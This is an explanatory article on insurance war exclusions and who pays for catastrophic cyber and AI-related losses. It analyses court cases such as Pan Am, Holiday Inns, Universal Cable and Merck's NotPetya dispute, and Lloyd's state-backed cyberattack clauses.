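# War Exclusions, Attribution Disputes and Liability for Catastrophic Losses Caused by AI

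## What insurance covers, and why war is left out

A war exclusion is a term in an insurance policy that removes cover for loss caused by war or, in some wordings, by the hostile acts of a state. Most lines of insurance have one. Early versions dealt with ships and later ones with armies and bombs, but the exclusion now matters for computer damage too, because governments have launched some of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. AI complicates things further because it can help people build an attack or hide its origin, and can also cause an expensive failure with no attacker involved.

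Suppose an AI system helps someone write malicious software that stops factories and hospitals in a dozen countries, at a cost of billions of dollars. Many of the victims could expect their insurers to pay if a criminal gang released the software, but the insurers might owe them nothing if a military intelligence service did, even though the damage would be the same. The difference comes partly from how insurance contracts work and partly from what insurers believe they can afford to promise.

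### Who owes the money and who supplies it

Who owes compensation after a large loss is a question of legal liability, which courts settle under the law of negligence, contract or defective products. Who supplies the money is a separate question, and it may involve insurance, in which an insurer promises to pay for losses of a described kind in return for a fee, the premium. A company may be liable for a disaster and have no insurance to fund the debt, and an insurer may have to pay even when nobody is liable, as when lightning burns down a warehouse.

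In Liberty Mutual's *Commercial General Liability Declarations* (2023), an ordinary liability policy for construction work in Austin, Texas, the insurer promises to cover what the policyholder is "legally obligated to pay as damages" when somebody is hurt or somebody's property is damaged. The policy therefore pays for a liability that the policyholder already has. The insurer also promises to defend the policyholder against lawsuits. Both duties end once the insurer has paid damages up to the policy's limits, which are $2 million for any one occurrence and $4 million for most claims combined. A $10 million judgment would leave the company owing $8 million, unless it had bought more cover. Similarly, when an exclusion applies, the policyholder still owes the damages but the insurer doesn't pay them.

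### The main kinds of policy

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, and third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes to others. Property insurance is first-party cover. It pays to repair or replace buildings, machinery and stock, and often makes up income lost while a site is shut. General liability insurance, like that in the Austin policy, is third-party cover. So is professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, which protects against claims of negligence, mistakes and inadequate work (Greene, *Professional liability insurance*, 2025). Technology companies buy their own version of it.

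A standalone cyber policy, which specifically covers losses from computer attacks and failures, usually has a first-party part and a third-party part. According to the small-business guide *Cyber Insurance* from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the first-party part typically pays for recovering data, investigating the breach, extortion and lost income. The third-party part pays for lawsuits, settlements and responses to regulators. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *Cyber Insurance* (2022) that cyber policies may exclude physical damage and that some exclude losses from power or telecommunications outages the policyholder does not control. If hackers destroy a turbine, the owner may have to claim for the turbine under its property policy and for the data under its cyber policy.

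An AI failure can lead to a claim under any of these policies. The US law firm Fenwick argues in *The End of ‘Silent AI’* that which policy applies usually depends much more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology behind it. If employees paste confidential data into a chatbot, the cyber policy may apply. If customers sue over a defect in AI software, that is an errors and omissions claim. The injured party's lawyers choose how to frame the complaint, so they have some influence over which insurer has to respond.

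Large companies buy their cover in layers, since no single insurer wants the whole risk. For the year from June 2017, the drug maker Merck had 26 property policies in three layers, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The policies had total limits of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears itself. Leaving aside any lower limit for particular kinds of damage, a $1 billion loss would cost Merck $150 million and its insurers $850 million. A $3 billion loss would exhaust the insurance and leave Merck to pay $1.25 billion. Much of a loss in the billions may therefore be uninsured even if no war exclusion applies.

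Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take a share of an insurer's premiums and in return pay a share of its claims. This spreads the losses from a local disaster across the world's financial markets. Cyber insurers rely heavily on reinsurance. GAO cites a 2021 estimate that insurers passed on 35 to 45 percent of their cyber premiums to reinsurers. If reinsurers refuse to cover a risk, the insurers that sell policies to businesses will find it hard to keep covering it.

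### Who has to prove what

Every policy has an insuring clause, which sets out what the insurer covers, and a list of exclusions, which remove some of that cover. In a dispute, the policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the insuring clause. The burden of proof then passes to the insurer, which must show that an exclusion applies. The New Jersey Appellate Division stated this rule, and the insurance broker Lockton, in *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*, describes it as general across all forms of insurance. If a fact stays unproved, the side with the burden of proving it loses.

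How much a policyholder must prove depends on the insuring clause. Merck's policies covered "all risks of physical loss or damage to property" and counted the corruption of computer data as damage, so under that clause the policyholder has to show little beyond the damage. The same policies also covered income lost when computers failed without physical damage, but only if the failure resulted directly from a malicious act against the company. A policyholder who cannot show what made its computers fail may not meet that requirement. Uncertainty about the cause therefore helps the policyholder only once the loss falls within the insuring clause.

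At that point the insurer needs evidence, and for a war exclusion that can mean evidence of attribution, meaning who carried out or directed the act. In 1977, New Jersey's supreme court held an insurer to a "demanding standard" of proof under policies that excluded losses from lifting more than a crane's registered capacity. The insurer met that standard because its evidence went unrebutted and the policyholder had admitted that the crane was overloaded, whereas governments rarely admit to launching cyberattacks.

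Courts also lean towards the policyholder when they interpret exclusions. American courts generally read insuring clauses broadly and exclusions narrowly, and if the wording can fairly bear two meanings, they choose the one that preserves cover. They reason that insurers write the policies, know the risks and could have drafted more clearly. New Jersey's courts, however, insist on a "fair interpretation" and will not treat plain wording as ambiguous to help a policyholder.

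English law is less generous to policyholders, which matters because it often governs policies written in London. In *Impact Funding Solutions Limited v AIG Europe Insurance Ltd* (2016), the UK Supreme Court considered a law firm's professional liability policy. A litigation funder had lent the firm's clients money to run their cases, which the firm held and spent on their behalf. The firm mishandled the cases, breaching its own contract with the funder, and a judge awarded the funder about £580,000 in damages. Because the firm was insolvent, the funder sought payment from its insurer. The policy excluded liability for breach of contracts under which others supplied services to the firm, and the funder asked the court to read that exclusion narrowly. The court refused. Lord Hodge explained that the rule of narrow reading applies to clauses that reduce a liability the law would otherwise impose,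 such as liability for negligence. An insurer's duty to pay comes only from the contract, so the cover and the exclusions have to be read together to find out what the insurer promised. Wording is read against the insurer "in a case of real doubt", and he saw none. He accepted that a court may sometimes need to read an exclusion narrowly to keep it consistent with the purpose of the insurance. A loosely worded war exclusion is therefore probably a weaker defence for an insurer in New Jersey than in London.

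### When a policy says nothing

Insurers worry about risks that their policies do not mention because, under these rules, they may have to pay for something they never thought about or charged for if the insuring clause is broad and no exclusion applies. In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), the UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, defined "silent" cyber risk as the risk in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, and told insurers to charge for it, exclude it or cap it. Lloyd's *War & NCBR Exposures* (the initials stand for nuclear, chemical, biological and radioactive weapons) similarly warns that underwriters who mean to cover war should say so expressly, because a court may find that "remaining silent" gave more cover than anyone intended.

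Insurance for AI losses is going through the same change. Older policies seldom mention AI, so a good deal of silent cover may exist today. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising out of generative AI, which insurers can add to general liability policies. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use the exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how many would use them.

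### Why insurers leave out war

Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market whose members form syndicates to take on risks, were adding war exclusions to marine policies in the eighteenth century, as wars made shipping more dangerous. The exclusion later spread to nearly all types of insurance. The standard American general liability policy, as quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2025), excludes injury or damage arising "directly or indirectly" out of war, "including undeclared or civil war".

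Insurers give two reasons for excluding war, and one is that they cannot price the risk. A New Jersey court wrote in 1992 that war exclusions exist for circumstances in which it is "impossible to evaluate the risks", since insurers base premiums on civilian experience, which does not predict losses in war. An underwriter can count warehouse fires over fifty years and expect a similar number next year, but cannot do the same with invasions.

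The other reason is accumulation, which means many policies suffering loss from one event at the same time. Insurance works by pooling losses that arrive more or less independently. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a one in 1,000 chance every year of a fire costing $10 million. It should expect about ten fires and $100 million in claims a year. A year with twenty or more fires would happen only about once in three centuries, so the insurer can safely charge each policyholder a little more than $10,000 a year. If the same losses came instead from a single event that struck all 10,000 policyholders at once, the average would still be $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the other. A premium that was fair on average would then be no use to the insurer or its customers.

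War is closer to the second case than the first, but it is not completely uninsurable. Shipowners have long been able to buy war cover separately, at its own price. Lloyd's requires most policies to exclude war, but syndicates may cover it with Lloyd's agreement if they monitor their total exposure. Most classes of liability insurance are exempt from the requirement to exclude war, but cyber insurance is not. The rules seem intended to keep war risk from building up, unpriced and uncounted, across thousands of ordinary policies.

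Lloyd's defines war to include invasion, civil war and the acts of foreign enemies, but not terrorism, riots or strikes. Whether a bombing counts as war can therefore depend on who planted the bomb.

This line was tolerable for a long time because wars were usually easy to recognize by their soldiers and shellfire. A state can now do damage on that scale without physical force. NotPetya, malicious software that US authorities attribute to Russian military intelligence, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. It spread through software shared by companies in many countries, producing the kind of accumulated losses that insurers fear in war. Lockton raises the same concern about cyberattacks in wartime, when one event could hit thousands of policyholders. Lloyd's concluded that some state cyberattacks should be treated like war even if nobody fires a shot, and its *State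 backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) describes its rules as a way to manage the systemic risk that such attacks can pose.

The risk that one event will cause losses on many policies at once is a reasonable argument for excluding very large cyber losses, but a weaker one for making the exclusion depend on a state's involvement. States have more money and patience than most criminals, so their involvement may be a fair sign that an attack could be very large, but losses accumulate because many policyholders rely on the same software. A criminal's worm, or a faulty update to an AI system that thousands of firms use, could affect just as many policies, and an exclusion confined to war and state action would not apply to either.

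## What courts have counted as war

Older war exclusions rarely define "war", so judges have had to define it. American courts generally read it as armed hostilities between governments, or between bodies that act as governments, whether or not anyone has declared war. Many property policies also exclude "hostile or warlike action", a wider phrase that a New Jersey appeals court took in 2023 to require military action. An insurer that relies on either term has to show who did the damage and what kind of act it was. Insurers lost three well-known cases about violence in the Middle East because no government had done the damage. A group of insurers also lost in the litigation over the NotPetya malware, even though the court was willing to suppose that a government was responsible.

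### Losses that fell within the exclusion

Insurers have won when armed forces caused the loss in the course of fighting. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division discussed several of these cases when it reviewed the history of the exclusion in the Merck litigation. After a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania in 1915, the beneficiaries of a passenger's life policy argued that he had not been a combatant. The New York courts held that he had still died from war, because the German navy had sunk the ship on its government's orders while Germany was at war with Britain.

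The lack of a declaration of war has not usually helped policyholders either. In 1953 a New Jersey court considered the life policy of an American soldier killed by a mine in Korea, where the fighting was officially a "police action". The court held that "war" in a private contract has its ordinary meaning, "actual hostilities between the armed forces of two or more nations", and that it would be absurd to say the fighting in Korea was not war. A Pennsylvania court had ruled the opposite way, reasoning that Korea was not a war in the constitutional sense, but most of the later decisions that the New Jersey court cited favored the insurers.

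A war exclusion can apply even if the act involved no weapon and the victim was not a target. In a 1970 case, a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft drifted onto a milk company's property near Saigon and burned it. A federal judge in California applied the exclusion without requiring the insurer to identify the pilot, because somebody had "obviously" dropped the flare in connection with military operations. He also noted older authority that putting out a navigation light can be a hostile act if done for a hostile purpose. An attack on computers is therefore not outside a war exclusion merely because it causes no explosion.

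### The hijacked Pan Am aircraft

In September 1970 two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group, hijacked a Pan American Boeing 747 over London. They forced the crew to fly to Beirut, where other members loaded explosives, and then to Cairo, where they let the passengers off and blew up the aircraft. The dispute over who should pay reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Later courts have treated its decision, *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1974), as the starting point for deciding what counts as war.

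Pan Am had insured the aircraft for about $24.3 million under "all risk" policies, which cover any physical loss they do not exclude. The policies excluded "war, invasion, civil war, revolution, rebellion, insurrection or warlike operations", declared or not. Another clause excluded seizure or destruction by a government or its agents, or by any "military, naval or usurped power", in peace or war. Pan Am had bought separate war cover for those perils, partly in London and partly from the US government, so it would recover about $24 million even if the loss counted as war. The case mainly concerned which insurers would pay, although Pan Am stood to lose about $288,000 and possibly some interest.

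Under New York law, the all risk insurers had to show that their reading of an exclusion was the only reasonable one. They argued that the hijacking was an act of guerrilla war and presented extensive evidence about the Middle East during a 24-day trial. The judges thought much of that evidence was "hearsay, propaganda, speculation and conjecture".

The insurers' war argument failed because the court held that war involves only "entities that constitute governments at least de facto in character", meaning those that rule in practice, whatever their legal title. The PFLP had between 600 and 1,200 members. It occupied a camp and an airstrip in Jordan, but the Jordanian government had tolerated the camp, and the airstrip was empty desert. No Arab state recognized the group, and it had never claimed to be a state. It received money and arms from China and North Korea, but the court held that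 support from states did not make it a government.

The insurers also lost on "warlike operations", a somewhat wider term. The trial judge had refused to apply it to a political group that neither worked for nor represented a government and had attacked civilians of a neutral country, far from any fighting and mainly for publicity. The appeal judges agreed, adding that the hijackers wore no insignia and that their acts had "criminal rather than military overtones". The clause on destruction by governments did not apply either, since no government or agent of one had taken the aircraft.

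The court also held it against the insurers that they could have excluded hijacking in plain words. Hijackers had taken more than 200 commercial aircraft in the previous decade, eight of them Pan Am's. By September 1969, London underwriters had drafted an exclusion for any act done "for political or terrorist purposes", whether or not the people responsible were agents of a state. The insurers on Pan Am's policies kept the older wording, and the court found them liable.

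### The Beirut hotel

A court soon used the Second Circuit's definitions to decide another case. In October 1975, rival militias began fighting for the Beirut district around the Holiday Inn. Fighters from the Phalange, a mainly Christian militia, occupied the hotel. The Mourabitoun, a militia of the largely Muslim left, fired on it and captured it in March 1976 with Palestinian help. The hotel company claimed on its all risk policy. The insurer, Aetna (a different company from the Aetna in the Pan Am case), argued that insurrection, civil war and war had caused the damage.

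Aetna's exclusion was worded more broadly than those of Pan Am's insurers. It excluded loss arising "directly or indirectly, proximately or remotely" from listed events, including "hostilities or warlike operations". Judge Haight of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *Holiday Inns, Inc. v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1983) that the broad causal wording did not matter because Aetna had not proved that any listed event had happened.

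The judge considered each possible party to a war. A de facto government, he said, has to make rival claims to territory, accompanied by "declarations of independence and sovereignty". The Phalange saw itself as the defender of the Lebanese state, but Lebanon still had a president, a prime minister and a parliament, and defending that government did not make the militia a government itself. The Palestine Liberation Organization had acknowledged Lebanese sovereignty in a 1969 agreement. Syria was a state, but it had sent forces to support the Lebanese government, and at the relevant time it was not at war with any other government.

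Aetna also failed to show that the fighting was an insurrection or a civil war. Both require an intention to overthrow the government, at least in the part of the country that the rebels want to separate. The Mourabitoun wanted to drive the Phalange out of the hotels, and Aetna could not prove that they wanted more. Judge Haight accepted that journalists and politicians invariably called the events a civil war, but he had to give the words "their insurance meaning". He classified the fighting as "civil commotion", which Holiday Inns had paid an extra premium to cover.

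An insurer can still win under the insurrection part of the exclusion without proving that a state was involved. According to the law firm Kennedys' *New York Federal Court Finds War Exclusion Precludes Coverage for Lawsuit*, a federal judge in 2022 applied a war exclusion to a lawsuit about the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The judge saw no need to decide whether the case involved war or warlike action, because it fell "squarely within the exclusion for 'insurrection'".

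### Hamas rockets and a television series

The most recent of the three Middle Eastern cases concerned *Dig*, a television series that NBCUniversal companies were filming in Jerusalem in the summer of 2014. When Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had long dominated Gaza, began firing rockets into Israel, the producers moved the filming abroad. They claimed about $7 million under a policy that covered the cost of escaping "imminent peril" and did not exclude terrorism (Sams 2019, *9th Circuit*). The insurer, Atlantic Specialty, agreed that the rockets were an imminent peril but rejected the claim under exclusions for "war, including undeclared or civil war" and "warlike action by a military force".

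Atlantic took two days to reach that decision. Its staff searched Google for news about Hamas and Israel and read one court ruling, the Holiday Inns case. The trial judge still agreed with Atlantic, because an ordinary person would easily call the conflict a war.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (2019). California law gives contract words their ordinary meaning unless a trade has given them a special meaning that both sides knew or should have known. The producers had offered expert evidence that insurers use "war" only for hostilities between governments, and Atlantic had not rebutted it. Atlantic's own letter refusing the claim had quoted a textbook that gave the word the same meaning.

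Hamas was a harder case than the PFLP because it ran hospitals and schools, collected revenue and had armed forces in Gaza. The court still held that it was not a government. Gaza was part of Palestine, where Hamas had recognized the authority of another body, the Palestinian Authority, and in June 2014 Hamas had agreed to give up its formal governing role. There was no evidence that it controlled Palestine's borders or airspace. The judges also gave weight to the US government's position, since it had never recognized Hamas as a sovereign and had listed it as a terrorist organization since 1997. "Warlike action" also required a government, and the judges thought firing unguided rockets at civilian areas was closer to terrorism anyway.

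The court ruled that Atlantic had broken its contract by relying on those two exclusions, and sent the question of insurrection back to the trial judge. It did not apply the usual rule that ambiguous wording counts against the insurer, because the producers were a sophisticated business whose own broker had supplied the standard wording. The California lawyers Knott, Brady and Ochoa Chavarria (2022) criticized the court for preferring a technical meaning to the plain one, and warned of sweeping effects on the state's insurance law. Their criticism is partly fair, because most people would call the events of 2014 a war. But a policyholder who buys terrorism cover might also be surprised to find that it doesn't apply because the terrorist group has become too well organized.

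The Ninth Circuit's deference to the executive may matter in other disputes. In an English case about the same fighting in Lebanon, which Judge Haight discussed, Mr Justice Mustill declined to ask the Foreign Secretary whether there had been a civil war. He reasoned that a government's view on a point of international law could not settle what an insurance contract meant. The Ninth Circuit was deciding the narrower question of whether Hamas was a sovereign, on which American courts ordinarily follow the executive.

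### NotPetya reaches Merck

NotPetya raised a different problem, because the suspect, the Russian state, was undoubtedly a government. The malware spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies doing business in Ukraine used to send tax and financial data to the Ukrainian government. Before mid-April 2017, the attackers broke into the systems of the Ukrainian company that made the program. They hid a back door in software updates that customers' computers routinely downloaded. The attackers got into Merck's systems through a server in Ukraine that checked for these updates automatically.

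On 27 June 2017 the attackers used this route to release NotPetya. It encrypted each machine's data, left the machine unusable, and then displayed a ransom demand, which some victims paid. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. Merck said this shut down production facilities and disrupted its research and sales. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil producer Rosneft and a large bank. There was no evidence that it killed or injured anyone.

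Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which several trade associations filed in Merck's support. Merck's policies had high enough limits to cover all of that above the deductible. The insurers did not dispute that the policies covered this kind of loss unless an exclusion applied. They relied on one for damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by any of the following:

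- a government or sovereign power, or any authority maintaining or using armed forces;
- military, naval or air forces;
- an agent of such a government, power, authority or force.

The insurers' consultant, the security firm Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers had very likely worked for or on behalf of Russia. Merck disputed this, but neither court that ruled on the exclusion had to decide who was right. According to Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, the company sued more than 30 insurers in 2018 and settled with more than 20. Eight insurers were still contesting $699 million of cover when the appeal was argued in February 2023.

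The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He noted that insurers had used virtually the same wording for many years while state cyberattacks became more common, and had never revised it to warn customers that such attacks were excluded. Merck could therefore reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to "traditional forms of warfare".

### Why the appeal court required military action

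The Appellate Division affirmed the judgment on 1 May 2023. It began from New Jersey's rule that courts read exclusions narrowly, and focused on the word "hostile" because the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit. The insurers, supported by a trade association for American insurers, argued for the broadest dictionary meaning, under which an act is hostile if it is unfriendly or shows ill will or a desire to harm. That reading would exclude any damage a government inflicted out of ill will.

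The judges replied that the exclusion required "the involvement of military action" and did not mention a government's ill will. New Jersey's courts had enforced exclusions whose terms clearly fitted the facts, but had never relied on the broadest dictionary definition to do so.

Experts on both sides agreed that "hostile or warlike action", or something close to it, had appeared in war exclusions since the 1950s. The court found no case in which anyone had applied such wording outside "a clear war or concerted military action". The insurers cited an earlier New Jersey ruling in which a war exclusion applied to Agent Orange, a herbicide the exclusion did not mention, but the people injured in that case were soldiers in a war. The court also drew on a 1922 decision that a collision between two ships in a wartime convoy was an ordinary accident at sea.

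The court then applied this meaning to the facts. The attackers had struck a civilian company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, and the court described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The exclusion therefore did not apply, whether or not a government was responsible.

### How well the argument holds up

The phrase "in time of peace or war" seems to count against the court's reading. If the exclusion applies in peacetime, it cannot be limited to wars, and a reader might conclude that it covers any harm states do to each other short of war. The opinion does not record the insurers making this argument, and there is a fairly good answer to it. Armed forces also act in peacetime, for example when one country bombs a single building in another or shells a border town, so the peacetime wording would still have an effect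 if the exclusion required military action. But that wording does make the trial judge's phrase about traditional warfare look too narrow.

The other feature is the list of people whose acts count, which includes governments and their agents as well as armed forces. The list identifies who has to act, while "hostile or warlike" describes what they have to do. Naming governments and their agents would seem unnecessary if only military action mattered, except that governments sometimes use people outside their armed forces for military ends. In an English case from the First World War that the Second Circuit discussed in 1974, a bomb exploded in the hold of the ship Tennyson five days after it left Brazil. The English court found that a German government agent had planted the bomb and treated the loss as a result of hostilities. The words about agents would cover a saboteur like that.

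The insurers' reading would have made the exclusion very broad. If "hostile" meant merely unfriendly, a policy might not cover medicines that spoiled because a foreign customs officer, annoyed with the company's home government, left them in the sun. Few buyers of an all risk policy would expect it to exclude such a loss.

But there was a middle reading, under which a hostile action is a deliberately destructive attack by a state, military or not. That would exclude NotPetya, if Russia was responsible, without excluding every spiteful act by an official. The court hardly considered this reading because the insurers argued for a much wider one. It also wrote that the clear meaning of a word in an exclusion is its "narrowest" one, which fits poorly with New Jersey's "fair interpretation" rule. An English court, applying an approach less protective of policyholders, might well take the middle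 reading seriously.

The court's description of the facts can also be challenged. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, and fighting continued in eastern Ukraine in June 2017. The attackers chose to spread the malware through software that businesses used to report to the Ukrainian government, and US authorities blame a Russian military intelligence agency. An insurer with good evidence could argue that the operation served a military objective and that Merck was a bystander, like the milk company near Saigon. The court would presumably answer that the target was civilian and the malware hit companies in many countries, but it did not examine the conflict in detail.

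Merck's supporters had a simpler argument, which resembles the one about hijacking in the Pan Am case. In their brief, the manufacturers pointed out that standard exclusions for malicious code existed before 2017, and that some of Merck's insurers had used them but those still in court had not. They also treated the industry's later revisions to its war wording as a tacit admission that the old wording did not cover NotPetya. That goes too far, since an insurer may rewrite a clause simply to avoid another lawsuit. The point about the unused exclusions is stronger, because the insurers could have avoided the dispute by using a clause that was already available.

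### What remains undecided

The Appellate Division declined the insurers' request to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would apply to, and ruled only that they had not shown that it applied to NotPetya. The court did not decide whether the exclusion would apply to an attack on a military network that spread to civilian companies, or to one that shut down a power grid to help an invading army. Both seem likely to meet the test it drew from the older cases, which is whether the act was "clearly connected to war or, at least, to a military action or objective". A hospital or factory damaged by such an attack might therefore lose its cover under the same wording that did not bar Merck's claim.

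The state's highest court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal, according to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Appeal* (2023), and its decision might have given clearer guidance. On 3 January 2024, just before the oral argument, three insurers told the justices that they had settled with Merck, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024), so the public doesn't know how much of the $699 million Merck recovered. The court dismissed the appeal later that month, which left the 2023 ruling as precedent in New Jersey but not binding elsewhere.

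The other large NotPetya case also ended without a ruling on the exclusion. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, sued Zurich American in Illinois in 2018 after the insurer refused a claim of more than $100 million under almost identical wording. The companies settled during the trial in 2022 and did not disclose the terms.

No reported decision since then appears to have applied a war exclusion to a cyberattack. This is weak evidence of how a court would rule if an insurer had a stronger case, because both disputes settled before a final judgment and the insurers had relied on wording that predates such attacks.

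## How insurers rewrote the exclusion for state cyberattacks

The trial judge in the Merck case ruled against the insurers partly because they had kept the same war wording while state cyberattacks became more common. In August 2022, before the appeal ended, Lloyd's of London sent its syndicates Market Bulletin Y5381, which required that, from 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies exclude the gravest state-backed cyberattacks. An insurer using one of the resulting clauses must prove that a state was behind the attack and, under most versions, either that the attack was part of a war or that it badly damaged a country. The insurer no longer has to argue that malware is "warlike".

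### What Lloyd's asked for

Lloyd's set five requirements. A law firm's briefing, Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), lists four of them. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the trade body for underwriting firms at Lloyd's, mentions the fifth, on definitions, in its list of approved clauses. A clause must:

- exclude loss from war, declared or not, unless the policy already has a war exclusion;
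- exclude loss from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
- make clear whether the exclusion also applies to computers outside the impaired state;
- give the insurer and policyholder a robust basis for agreeing which state, if any, was behind an attack;
- define its key terms clearly.

*Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) quoted a much broader sentence from the bulletin, which called for a clause excluding "losses arising from any state backed cyber-attack". On its own, that sentence would end cover for every theft of data by a foreign intelligence agency, but the five requirements are narrower. An underwriter may still cover a state attack that harms one company or a hundred, if it is not part of a war and no country suffers significant impairment. Underwriters may also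 choose whether to cover firms in other countries that the attack reaches by accident, as long as the wording is clear.

Lloyd's explained more of its reasoning in a second bulletin, Y5433, in May 2024. It accepted that systemic risk in cyber insurance does not come only from states, and that some state attacks pose no such risk. But it argued that a state may design an attack to cause widespread failure because it wants to disrupt another country. This argument has some force, since a ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay, whereas a state that wants disruption has less reason to hold back. The argument is weaker for damage that the attacker did not intend, and much of the damage NotPetya did outside Ukraine may have been unintended.

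### Seven types of clause

Insurers and brokers wrote dozens of clauses in response. Lloyd's sorted them into seven types to monitor how much risk its syndicates were taking under each. It requires the firms that run the syndicates to report their use of the clauses twice a year.

| Type | State cyberattack that is part of a war | Other state cyberattacks | Status at Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
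| 2 | Excluded | Excluded if the attack significantly impairs a state | Allowed |
| 3 | Excluded | As Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered | Allowed |
| 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | As Type 3 | Banned since 1 January 2025 |
| 5 | As Type 2 or 3 | Tests of forceful response by a state and of broad infrastructure impact replace the impairment test | Allowed |
| 6 | Falls short of Y5381 | Falls short of Y5381 | Allowed only until Lloyd's temporary permission expires |
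| 7 | No clause, or one that breaks the rules | No clause, or one that breaks the rules | Banned since 1 July 2024 for insurance and 1 January 2025 for reinsurance |

The ban on Type 4 clauses affects bystanders. Suppose one country's army wipes an enemy's railway computers during an invasion, and the malware spreads to a hotel chain in a distant neutral country. The chain's insurer would pay under a Type 4 clause but not under a Type 3 clause.

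Lloyd's said this cover was outside its "standard risk appetite" and phased it out. From April 2024, only syndicates it had assessed as "Advanced" could use Type 4 clauses, and only to renew existing policies. Since January 2025, a syndicate that wants to cover neutral bystanders can only do so through a distinct grant of cover, such as a separate product. Policyholders can therefore still buy the protection if an insurer offers it, but they no longer get it as an exception inside an exclusion. This arrangement is much like the separate war cover that Pan Am bought for its aircraft, and it lets Lloyd's see how much wartime risk its syndicates have accepted.

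### The most widely used clause

The LMA published model clauses that underwriters can use instead of writing their own. Its most widely adopted wording, according to Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, is LMA5567, a Type 3 clause. The version known as LMA5567A, or Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from 18 January 2023. It removes cover for "that part of any loss" that falls within one of three limbs, as lawyers call the alternative parts of a clause:

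- the war limb excludes loss "directly or indirectly arising from a war";
- the wartime cyber limb excludes loss from a cyber operation carried out as part of a war, or of the immediate preparation for one;
- the impacted state limb excludes loss from a cyber operation that causes a state to become an "impacted state".

War here means "armed conflict involving physical force", either by one state against another or as part of a civil war, rebellion, revolution, insurrection, "military action" or seizure of power. Two governments that only hack each other are therefore not at war, however much damage they do. The definition is broader than the one that American courts applied to the older exclusions, because it does not require military action to be carried out by a government. An insurer with this wording would have had a better argument about the Hamas rockets than Atlantic Specialty did.

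The rewritten exclusion defines a cyber operation as the use of computers by a state, or by someone it directs or controls, to disrupt a computer system or to copy, remove, alter or destroy the information in it. The definition omits "hostile", the word on which Merck's insurers lost, and does not require the act to be military. There is no longer any need to decide whether an attack on accounting software resembles an attack by an army, but the insurer still has to prove that a state was responsible.

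The part of the clause on wartime cyberattacks sets no minimum level of harm, so it excludes even a single small business's loss if the attack was part of a war. The words about immediate preparation seem aimed at an attack that knocks out a country's communications hours before troops cross the border. But the clause does not specify how close to the fighting an attack must be to count as "immediate" preparation, or whether the exclusion applies if the attacker prepares for a war and then calls it off.

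The impacted state limb applies even without a war, but only if a cyber operation has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning. The impact on functioning must come through disruption to an essential service, such as banking, health care or utilities. "State" means a sovereign state, so harm to Maryland counts only as harm to the United States.

The limb makes an exception for computers that the policyholder or one of its service providers uses and that are physically outside the impacted state. Loss from the operation's effect on those computers stays covered, wherever the company is based. If a foreign state cripples one country's payment system with malware that also infects a retailer, the exclusion applies to the retailer's tills in that country but not to its warehouse computers abroad. A retailer based in the impacted country might even keep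 its cover for data that it stores on a cloud provider's servers abroad.

The exception begins "Paragraph 1.3 shall not apply", so it lifts only the impacted state limb of the exclusion. The clause does not protect a computer in a neutral country if the cyber operation was part of a war. Insurers and policyholders are therefore likely to argue a lot about the phrase "part of a war", which the clause does not define.

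### Broader and narrower wordings

The simplest model clause is LMA5564A, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023). It excludes every cyber operation, with no threshold of harm and no exception for computers abroad. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a dentist's patient records, the dentist would have no cover for the consequences. This breadth should lead to fewer kinds of dispute, since an insurer would have little to prove except the state's involvement, but it leaves the buyer with much less cover.

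The reinsurer Munich Re drafted its own *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion*, which resembles LMA5567A and has the same exception in the same place. Some of its definitions favor the policyholder, and it does not mention preparation for war. It defines a cyber operation as affecting information in a computer system "of or in another sovereign state", which would probably not include a government's attack on a foreign company's servers in that government's own territory. The definition also leaves out copying, so pure espionage is not excluded. However, the exclusion defines war as "the use of physical force" by one state against another, which a single air strike might satisfy, while the LMA version requires an armed conflict.

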